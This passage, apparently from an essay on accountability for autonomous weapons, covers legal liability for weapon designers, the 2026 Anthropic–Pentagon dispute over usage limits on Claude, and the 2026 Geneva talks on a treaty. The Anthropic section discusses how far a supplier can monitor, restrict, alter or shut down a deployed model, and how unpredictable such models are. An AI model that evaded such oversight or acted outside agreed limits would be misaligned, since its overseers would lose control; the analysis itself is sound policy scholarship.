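The harder obstacle is intention. The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct an attack against civilians. An engineer who secretly programs a drone to hunt ambulances has that intention, and could be guilty even if the soldier who launches it knows nothing about the programming, but almost no real case will be like this. The lawyer Marta Bo has shown that much depends on whether knowingly accepting a risk of hitting civilians can count as intention. If it can, a commander who launches a weapon despite strong evidence that it attacks civilians might be guilty, and perhaps so might the engineer who concealed that evidence. Otherwise, both may escape conviction.

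International judges have disagreed about how much risk-taking to include. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, but excluded negligence. A reckless engineer sees the danger and goes ahead without a good reason, while a negligent one fails to see a danger that a careful engineer would have seen. Most design faults that kill people result from negligence, as when someone forgets a test, misunderstands how a crew will use a screen or relies on an average.

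A developer could also be liable as an accomplice, but only if there is a crime to assist. If a commander honestly and reasonably mistakes a bus for a military lorry, the commander commits no war crime, so the software's designer can't be an accomplice to one. Where there is a crime, the ICC's rules require the accomplice to have acted *for the purpose* of helping it happen, while other courts have required only that the accomplice knew they were helping. An engineer who only wants the drone to sell would probably not be liable under the ICC's rules but might be under the knowledge standard.

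Courts have convicted suppliers who clearly knew how their products would be used. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying the pesticide Zyklon B when they knew that the SS used it to murder people in concentration camps. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician at the same firm, because there was no evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical used to make mustard gas.

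None of these convictions depended on a faulty product. The goods worked, and the suppliers knew whom they were helping and how. Drosihn's acquittal also suggests that criminal law may have limited use inside large weapons firms, where many engineers know something about a product's use but cannot stop a sale.

### Should the law change?

Designers may therefore deserve moral blame for a death but face no legal liability. An engineer who carelessly designs a confusing display is at fault by ordinary professional standards. But the engineer has probably committed no war crime, and if the display was on an American weapon, the victims of an attack will find it very hard to win damages from the firm.

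The best argument for leaving the law this way is that governments should choose weapons and answer for those choices. A navy might knowingly accept a less reliable identification system because it needs a faster one. Suing the manufacturer over that choice would blame the wrong party. Fear of lawsuits could also make engineers too cautious, much as fear of blame delayed the approval of insulin in Chomanski's example. Secret evidence creates a fairness problem for manufacturers as well as victims.

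The argument from cost is less convincing. Brennan pointed out that if contractors can pass nearly all their costs on to the government, the threat of a lawsuit should hardly affect them. Protecting contractors from lawsuits also leaves the losses from an accident with the victims, who had no say in the design.

The main argument for change is that manufacturers control much of the information. They know what they tested and what they left out, and legal reviews before purchase can miss dangers a firm never looked for. A lawmaker could keep the protection for designs the government itself chose, but deny it to firms that failed to test reasonably. Firms would then have a reason to look for dangers as well as report them. Judges already examine some secret evidence in private, as the judge in the Raytheon case did, so lawyers and experts with security clearance might be able to test more of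 it. Neither change would help families to whom the manufacturer owes no duty of care, so a reform meant for civilians would have to create that duty.

The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay instead. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one could be convicted of a crime. She concluded that states should be liable for these "war torts", wrongs that call for compensation, even without proof of fault. She modelled this on the rule that anyone who carries on an unusually dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

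Under such a rule, the families of those killed on Flight 655 would not have had to prove that Aegis had a defect, or learn how it worked. The United States did agree in a 1996 settlement with Iran, eight years after the shootdown, to provide $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims, or $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. But it did not admit liability, and nothing obliges it to compensate families in future cases.

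States would have to agree to war torts, and those that fight the most wars have the least reason to agree. A rich state might also treat civilian deaths as an expense. Taxpayers would fund the compensation, so the firm that employs the engineers would pay only if the state recovered the money from it. The state could recover money from the firm more easily than a bereaved family could, since it wrote the contract and may have access to the secret records. But it might have no claim if its own officials had approved the faulty design.

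## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier sets limits on use

States can use contracts to make suppliers answer for faulty weapons, and in 2026 the US company Anthropic tried to use one to limit what a state did with its product. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. It then labelled Anthropic a risk to national security, and the two have been in court since March.

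### From negotiation to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

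That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

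Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. One day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

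Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

### What the company says it knows

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to control them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In an earlier email, he had told officials that the limits came from the company's knowledge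 of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes".

This is a good argument if tracing is a condition of control. Models like Claude are trained on enormous amounts of data and sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend, a risk that grows without supervision. The people who trained and tested the model are well placed to know how often this happens. An officer who has only seen Claude summarise intelligence reports has little basis for predicting how it would tell a soldier from a farmer. If its makers can't predict this either, perhaps nobody can, and a weapon that relied on Claude would fail the tracing condition.

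Anthropic could have warned the Pentagon about the risk instead of refusing to supply the model, but the Pentagon could not have accepted that risk on the farmer's behalf. Refusing protects the farmer better than a warning, at least until another firm supplies a model.

However, the argument supports a limit only while it remains true. Amodei was describing the models of February 2026, and Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April. A company that bases a restriction on test results should be able to say which results would lead it to lift the restriction. Amodei named no error rate or test in his statement.

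Amodei's case against mass surveillance is different, because here the worry is mainly that the technology would work. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that some of this is legal only because the law has not caught up. He may be right, but this is mostly an objection to the law rather than a report of a fault in the company's product, and the company's engineers have no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

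### Who decides how force is used?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Those decisions, he wrote, belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, makes the point more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a vendor who can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

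The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reported. On this view, the dispute was about who sets the limits, and the Pentagon had good reason to care. If an army had forty software suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check every mission against forty lists, and voters could not remove the executives who wrote them. Another firm might forbid using its software to defend an ally that its owners dislike. People who welcome Anthropic's limits may not accept the same power in the hands of a company whose politics they detest.

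The limits were also open to interpretation. It is unclear, for example, whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a system that shoots down incoming aircraft by itself. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If true, this is the strongest fact in the government's favour, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

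Amodei answered that the Pentagon may choose whichever contractors it likes, and he offered to help it move to another one. That is a fair reply to the charge of seeking a veto. Elected leaders decide how a country fights, but that does not oblige every company to provide the means. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), former officials and retired officers, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, complained that the government was punishing an American firm with a power meant for keeping out foreign adversaries.

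The strength of the reply depends on how many firms sell comparable models. If many do, the state can easily buy from another when one refuses. But if only two or three firms can build the best models and all of them impose the same limits, they have in effect made defence policy. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies on the government's classified networks, so in early 2026 its terms mattered more than those of most other suppliers.

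Restricting the model to "lawful" uses also constrains the department less than it seems to, because the department is the first to interpret the law and can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Legislation would be a better safeguard than either a company's terms or a department's assurances. Rosen (2026), who heads an Oxford programme on technology policy, reads the dispute as a failure of governance. That seems right, since Congress could have decided both questions instead of leaving the two sides to negotiate them.

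### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2011 on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
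| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The judges upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The appeals court judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas warned of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant to stop deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions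 the government dislikes.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, but Katsas raised its unpredictability at the hearing in May. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and said the problem was its own lack of trust in the company. But if all such models are equally opaque, replacing an untrusted supplier with a trusted one does not make an autonomous weapon more predictable.

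The label upheld by the appeals court remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

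### How much control does a contract give?

A usage limit seems to extend design-tier control into use, because the people who understand a system restrict what its users may do with it. In this case the control was weak. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The version for national security users scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version.

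The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore a promise by the Pentagon, and it worked only if officers kept it. The contract clause would not by itself have stopped a drone running on Claude from firing. Tracking requires the machine itself to respond to the limit. To achieve that, Anthropic would have had to train Claude to refuse or build the limit into the drone's software.

Training is a much stronger form of control, and it worried the appeals court. The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". This is a problem for Umbrello's proposal that makers monitor a weapon throughout its lifecycle and redesign it when its behaviour drifts. Anthropic could not monitor Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and the judges treated its ability to redesign the model as part of the danger. The Pentagon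 and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. If they shared more of what they learn from using the model, Anthropic could correct faults without access to military systems.

A firm that cannot see how customers use its product has to ask them. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad as a reason to doubt the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. A military would understandably dislike such questions while its forces are in action, but if it treats them as evidence of disloyalty, suppliers will stop asking them, and fewer people will be in a position to meet the tracing condition.

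The limits also covered less of military targeting than the dispute might suggest, and the surveillance clause protected only Americans. Amodei supported uses that included intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Ekelhof found that most of the important targeting decisions are made during that work. A program that put an outdated record or the wrong man on a target list would not have broken Anthropic's terms, as long as a human approved the strike.

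Those gaps affect what it means to call a designer a stakeholder. Anthropic knew how Claude fails, so it had a good claim to be heard on which weapons Claude could safely control. Its values gave it a reason to turn down work, which is a weaker claim, and its commercial interests gave it no claim over how a weapon should behave. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity, but even if he was right, the technical warning could still be true. The foreign civilians whom an autonomous weapon might kill had no representative in the negotiations.

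### Google and Microsoft

In two earlier disputes, the outcome depended heavily on who inside the company objected and on what the company controlled. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google let its contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees had won a say over their projects, which many of the AI professionals in CSET's survey felt they lacked.

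Their success did not stop the programme, as other contractors continued the work. Maven grew into the Palantir platform that Central Command was using before the strike on the school at Minab. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. A company can withdraw a limit it has set for itself whenever its managers or the market change, so such a limit is not reliable protection for the victims of a future war.

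Microsoft had more direct control because it ran the servers and could enforce its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

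This was close to what the Pentagon said it feared, a supplier switching off a service during a conflict. Microsoft was able to do that, and did so after journalists told it what was happening. Anthropic was penalised even though it did not have that ability.

### Does refusing change who answers?

Himmelreich's definition of control can be applied to suppliers as well as commanders. Supplying a model does not bring about any particular attack, so a supplier fails his first condition, much as the legal adviser did in Ekelhof's strike. A supplier would meet the second condition if no other firm could provide a suitable model, because withholding its own would then prevent the attack. Once OpenAI had an agreement, Anthropic could control only whether its own model was used. A firm that agrees to supply its model is still responsible for that choice, even if a competitor would have agreed instead.

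A firm that refuses and is replaced is not responsible for what the replacement's model does. It remains responsible for faults in what it has already delivered, which matters here because the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. It may also have a forward-looking duty to pass on what it knows. If Anthropic found that language models misjudge targets in certain ways, a rival's model could well do the same, and the Pentagon's testers should hear about it even from a supplier they have dismissed. The replacement firm has less excuse if something goes wrong, because after so public a quarrel it could hardly claim that nobody had raised the danger.

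If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without limits on its use, more of the responsibility would have shifted to the state. The government would have made the decision that Anthropic refused to make, so officials would deserve most of the blame for a bad result. Even then, Anthropic would have owed them competent work and honest test results, including any that showed the model's faults.

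Hegseth chose exclusion instead, which leaves a supplier free to refuse but makes refusal very expensive. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Taddeo and Blanchard require anyone who accepts responsibility for a weapon to do so voluntarily, and a firm that agrees under that threat is hardly acting voluntarily. The firm may still deserve blame for supplying a model it knew was unfit, particularly if it could have survived the losses from refusing. But a government that penalises suppliers for setting limits should answer for more of the harm those limits might have prevented.

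## The Geneva talks of 2026 and rules for the whole life of a weapon

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so one supplier's limits no longer apply when a government buys from another. A treaty could set the same limits for every state that joined. In November 2026 states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. The meeting was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st without a decision to negotiate.

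### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference gave a Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the legal news site Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block either outcome.

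Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. On Friday night the majority made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. It first accepted an instrument that would be presumed to be a protocol, then gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

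The experts could write the same rules under either verb. But the earlier wording would have settled that there should be some prohibitions, and now any state can reopen that question at every session.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Different weapons need different controls, but if each state sets its own standard, no one else can judge its control inadequate.

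Counts of the treaty's supporters vary. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) put the number of states in favour of negotiations at 76 in September. Seventy of them were voting members of the CCW, just over half of its voting membership. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the middle of the November conference, gives the higher figure of 98. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test, so part of the increase may come from how the campaigners counted.

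Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### What the drafts require, and of whom

The experts can build on a set of "elements" for an instrument, which they adopted in September 2026. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), contains the wording they had provisionally agreed on by then. The table compares that wording with what had happened by September, according to Human Rights Watch and the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

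| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time | The requirement of control and human judgement remained |
| Learning | States should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | The elements still addressed a weapon's functions within its mission parameters |
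| Design | States must take the prohibitions and requirements into account in design, development and use | References to design and development had gone |
| Manufacture | States shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | The chair had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing |
| Testing | States should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, train their users, and reduce bias in data and automation bias | Measures for various stages of the life cycle remained |
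| Accountability | States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions. States must investigate possible violations through "effective internal mechanisms" | Measures on responsibility and accountability remained |

The December draft places no duty on companies and does not acknowledge their responsibility for what they build. It refers to them only indirectly, in a clause encouraging states to exchange information on their legal reviews while respecting "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". That clause acknowledges companies' interest in secrecy.

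An engineer might still come under the accountability provisions, because these cover individuals' decisions about autonomous weapons, and under them states should consider responsibility across the entire life cycle. But under the next clause, states are to ensure individual accountability by operating the weapons within a chain of command, and a contractor's engineer does not normally belong to one. The practical measures that follow are understandable interfaces, instructions and training, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because they help *users* to understand a weapon.

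The dropped clause on design mattered most for the two-tier account because it extended the limits on use to the work of building the weapon. The paragraph on manufacturing was dropped for a more technical reason. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

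Another clause would have required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected when the December draft left it out. A similar requirement returned in the July draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but the final report included none of the four adjectives.

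The Washington Post reported how this happened, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua summarised its account (谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). On the last day, in a session closed to cameras and civil society observers, American and Russian diplomats pushed through large cuts. Each side had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), one of the cuts removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That requirement would have addressed the kind of decision support officers described in the Lavender case.

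The chair had also softened the wording on understanding. He told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". The tracing condition similarly accepts a person who is *in a position* to understand the weapon, but it also requires that person to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible. A manual that nobody reads makes a weapon understandable but does not ensure that anyone recognises this responsibility.

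Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. A particular enemy formation identified by the people planning an attack counts as a specific group of targets. If the planners instead give the weapon a category and it chooses which objects in that category to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This distinction resembles the one between Ekelhof's compound and Himmelreich's patrol, and it suits the two-tier account better than Umbrello's division between air and ground weapons.

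The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the second rule, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. This rule would mean the machine no longer had to make some of the hardest judgements, but it would not prevent recognition errors like the one in the invented dawn attack.

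Turkey showed how governments might resist duties that apply to industry. It joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report would affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data. A state can have good security reasons for keeping code secret, but if investigators can never see the code or the data, they may be unable to tell a designer's mistake from a planner's.

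Diplomats also speak of a "two-tier approach", which is unrelated to Umbrello's two tiers. A joint paper submitted to the CCW (2025) describes it as prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the design and use of others.

### Article 36 and the duty to review

Two rules already in force apply before a weapon reaches a battlefield. The first is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The British campaign group Article 36 is named after this rule.

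Article 36 places the duty to review a new weapon on the state, even when the state buys from a private firm. It does not require the firm to run tests or hand over results, so the state has to secure that evidence through its contract. The state also does not have to publish the review or appoint an independent reviewer. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules.

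Reviewers generally examine a weapon's normal or expected use. Given only the average error rate of 1 per cent, they might well have approved the drone that later attacked the bus. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets them give a more useful answer, such as allowing the drone to fly at midday over open country but not at dawn near a bus route. A condition like that would connect the two tiers if it reached the planners, but in a lawyer's file it would be as useless as the analysts' note about the school at Minab.

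Software also makes it difficult to time reviews, because an update can change what a weapon recognises after it has been reviewed. The December draft would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Someone must then decide which updates are significant, and the firm that wrote an update usually knows the most about it.

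### Directive 3000.09

The second rule is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 edition still requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Depending on the weapon, they may exercise that judgment when they decide where, when and against what to launch it, and the directive does not require a human to approve each attack.

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from senior officials twice:

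1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decide whether the plan is acceptable.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman decide again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

Lawyers review the weapon at both points. The officials need evidence that it will attack only within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request new instructions. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, and the armed forces must have suitable training and doctrine. If machine learning or an update changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again.

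The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from them, including supervised defences that protect a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot is probably exempt when it defends a base. It would still need testing and training, but not the two senior approvals.

By late September 2026 the government had still not published the update that the White House ordered in June, according to the Xinhua report. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

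According to the Xinhua report, several provisions of the 2023 directive also resemble those that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. The two positions are compatible if Washington accepts these standards as policy but not as an international commitment. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, so someone at risk from an American weapon has good reason to prefer a treaty that other states could hold the United States to.

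### Responsibility where control is greatest

Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode, who also co-wrote the study of air-defence systems, argued in a 2025 policy note that the debate starts too late. People usually imagine a weapon that has already done something wrong and ask what should happen next. That approach suits a conventional weapon, which its user clearly controls when using it. An autonomous weapon is most independent when in use, so people have the least direct control at the stage that receives the most attention.

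People have more control earlier in a weapon's life, during research, design, testing and procurement, when they can still make a wrong attack less likely. Conn and Bode conclude that institutions should be willing to hold people accountable for those early decisions, even if the harm comes years later. They also describe "policy knots", where design, policy and everyday practice depend on one another so closely that changing one affects the others. The Patriot's threat profile was one example, because its effects depended on the crews' training and the rules of engagement as well as on the software.

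The argument is convincing about how a weapon behaves in general but weaker about particular attacks. An engineer who sets the threshold for recognising a lorry has much more influence over the drone than a commander does in the second before it fires. But only the commander can choose the road and the hour. Who has the most control therefore depends on the decision, and responsibility should too, rather than falling entirely on the earliest stage.

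To put their proposal into practice, Conn and Bode recommend two tools. One is a framework published in 2024 by a research group at the standards association of the IEEE, an international engineering body. It covers the life of a military AI system from the first decisions about its purpose through design, testing, purchase and use to retirement, and identifies the important human decisions along the way. This makes it harder to blame "the system" for a failure, because at each stage someone chose the data, accepted a test result or signed a purchase order.

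The other tool is the Human Readiness Level scale, a 2021 standard of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. NASA's older Technology Readiness Levels rate how mature a technology is, from basic principles at level 1 to successful use at level 9. The human scale also has nine levels, but it rates how well developers have prepared a system for the people who will use it. A drone that flies perfectly could be at level 8 on the technology scale but level 3 on the human scale if nobody has tested whether planners understand its limits.

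The table matches the nine levels to the stages of a weapon's life and applies them to the drone that attacked the bus.

| Stage | Human Readiness Levels | What developers must have done | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1–2 | Studied relevant human abilities and behaviour, and turned the findings into concepts and guidelines | Find out how planners interpret error rates |
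| Requirements | 3 | Set requirements for human performance and for how people and system interact | Require separate error rates for light and weather, in a form planners can use |
| Design and prototypes | 4–5 | Compared designs, then tried prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Give planners the draft data sheet and see whether they notice that low sun is dangerous |
| Demonstration | 6 | Shown that the mature design works in a realistic simulation or real surroundings | Have a full team plan a dawn patrol with buses on the road |
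| Final testing and approval | 7–8 | Tested the system with representative users in operational conditions, then approved the completed system | Use ordinary staff officers rather than the firm's experts |
| Use | 9 | Used it successfully across its intended conditions while monitoring people and system together | Report every misidentified vehicle to the firm and warn other units |
| Retirement | None | The scale ends with use, but the IEEE framework continues | Withdraw the drone if the enemy adopts lorries that look like buses |

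Level 3 would probably have made the greatest difference, because the ministry's mistake of requesting a single average led to the others. For the Patriot, level 7 might have mattered most, because a test with ordinary crews, many friendly aircraft and almost no missiles could have shown how often the crews would believe a false alarm.

The scale comes close to measuring the first half of the tracing condition, whether people in the chain can understand what the system does. It does not cover the second half, since a planner can interpret every error rate correctly and still think that only the manufacturer is answerable for mistakes. The scale also concerns users rather than the people under attack, so a weapon designed to kill civilians could reach level 9 if its operators found it easy to use.

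### Do these rules join the two tiers?

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to covering the whole life of a weapon. The officials who approve a weapon must consider its design together with training and doctrine, which gives them a chance to notice when the engineers' assumptions do not match the planners'. But the directive governs the Pentagon, not its contractors, who have to run a test or report a fault only if the contract or another law requires it. Families of civilians who were attacked have had little success in American courts. The Anthropic dispute also showed that a contract may let a supplier see or control little after delivery.

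Article 36 and the Geneva drafts likewise address states, but states can pass a treaty's obligations on to companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to apply its prohibitions to people and firms through national law, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. A protocol on autonomous weapons could require states to make firms report error rates for the conditions in which an army will use a weapon, disclose faults they discover after delivery, and keep design records for investigators. Software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, and Turkey's statement shows that some governments would object. But the rules could begin with test results, which reveal much less than source code.

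Duties early in a weapon's life may weaken the responsibility placed on its users. A commander whose drone has passed a legal review, two senior approvals and nine readiness levels could reasonably think that other people have dealt with the risk. The paperwork, like the Patriot's display, may then become one more reason to trust the machine. Governments could also cite careful design to resist limits on use. Turkey stated in September that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control throughout a weapon's use. Umbrello would accept this reading, but many supporters of a treaty would find it too permissive.

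Defenders of early duties can reply that an engineer's responsibility does not replace the commander's. Good early work can even increase what the commander has to answer for. The commander could plead that, before the bus attack, the ministry had supplied only a single figure of 1 per cent. A commander who had a data sheet giving 16 per cent in low sun and still ordered a dawn patrol along that road would be reckless.

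The reply works only if the early stages produce specific information. Like a seller's warning, a certificate removes the commander's excuse only if it lists the conditions under which the weapon fails. A certificate also cannot replace limits that only the user can set, such as where a loitering munition may search and for how long.
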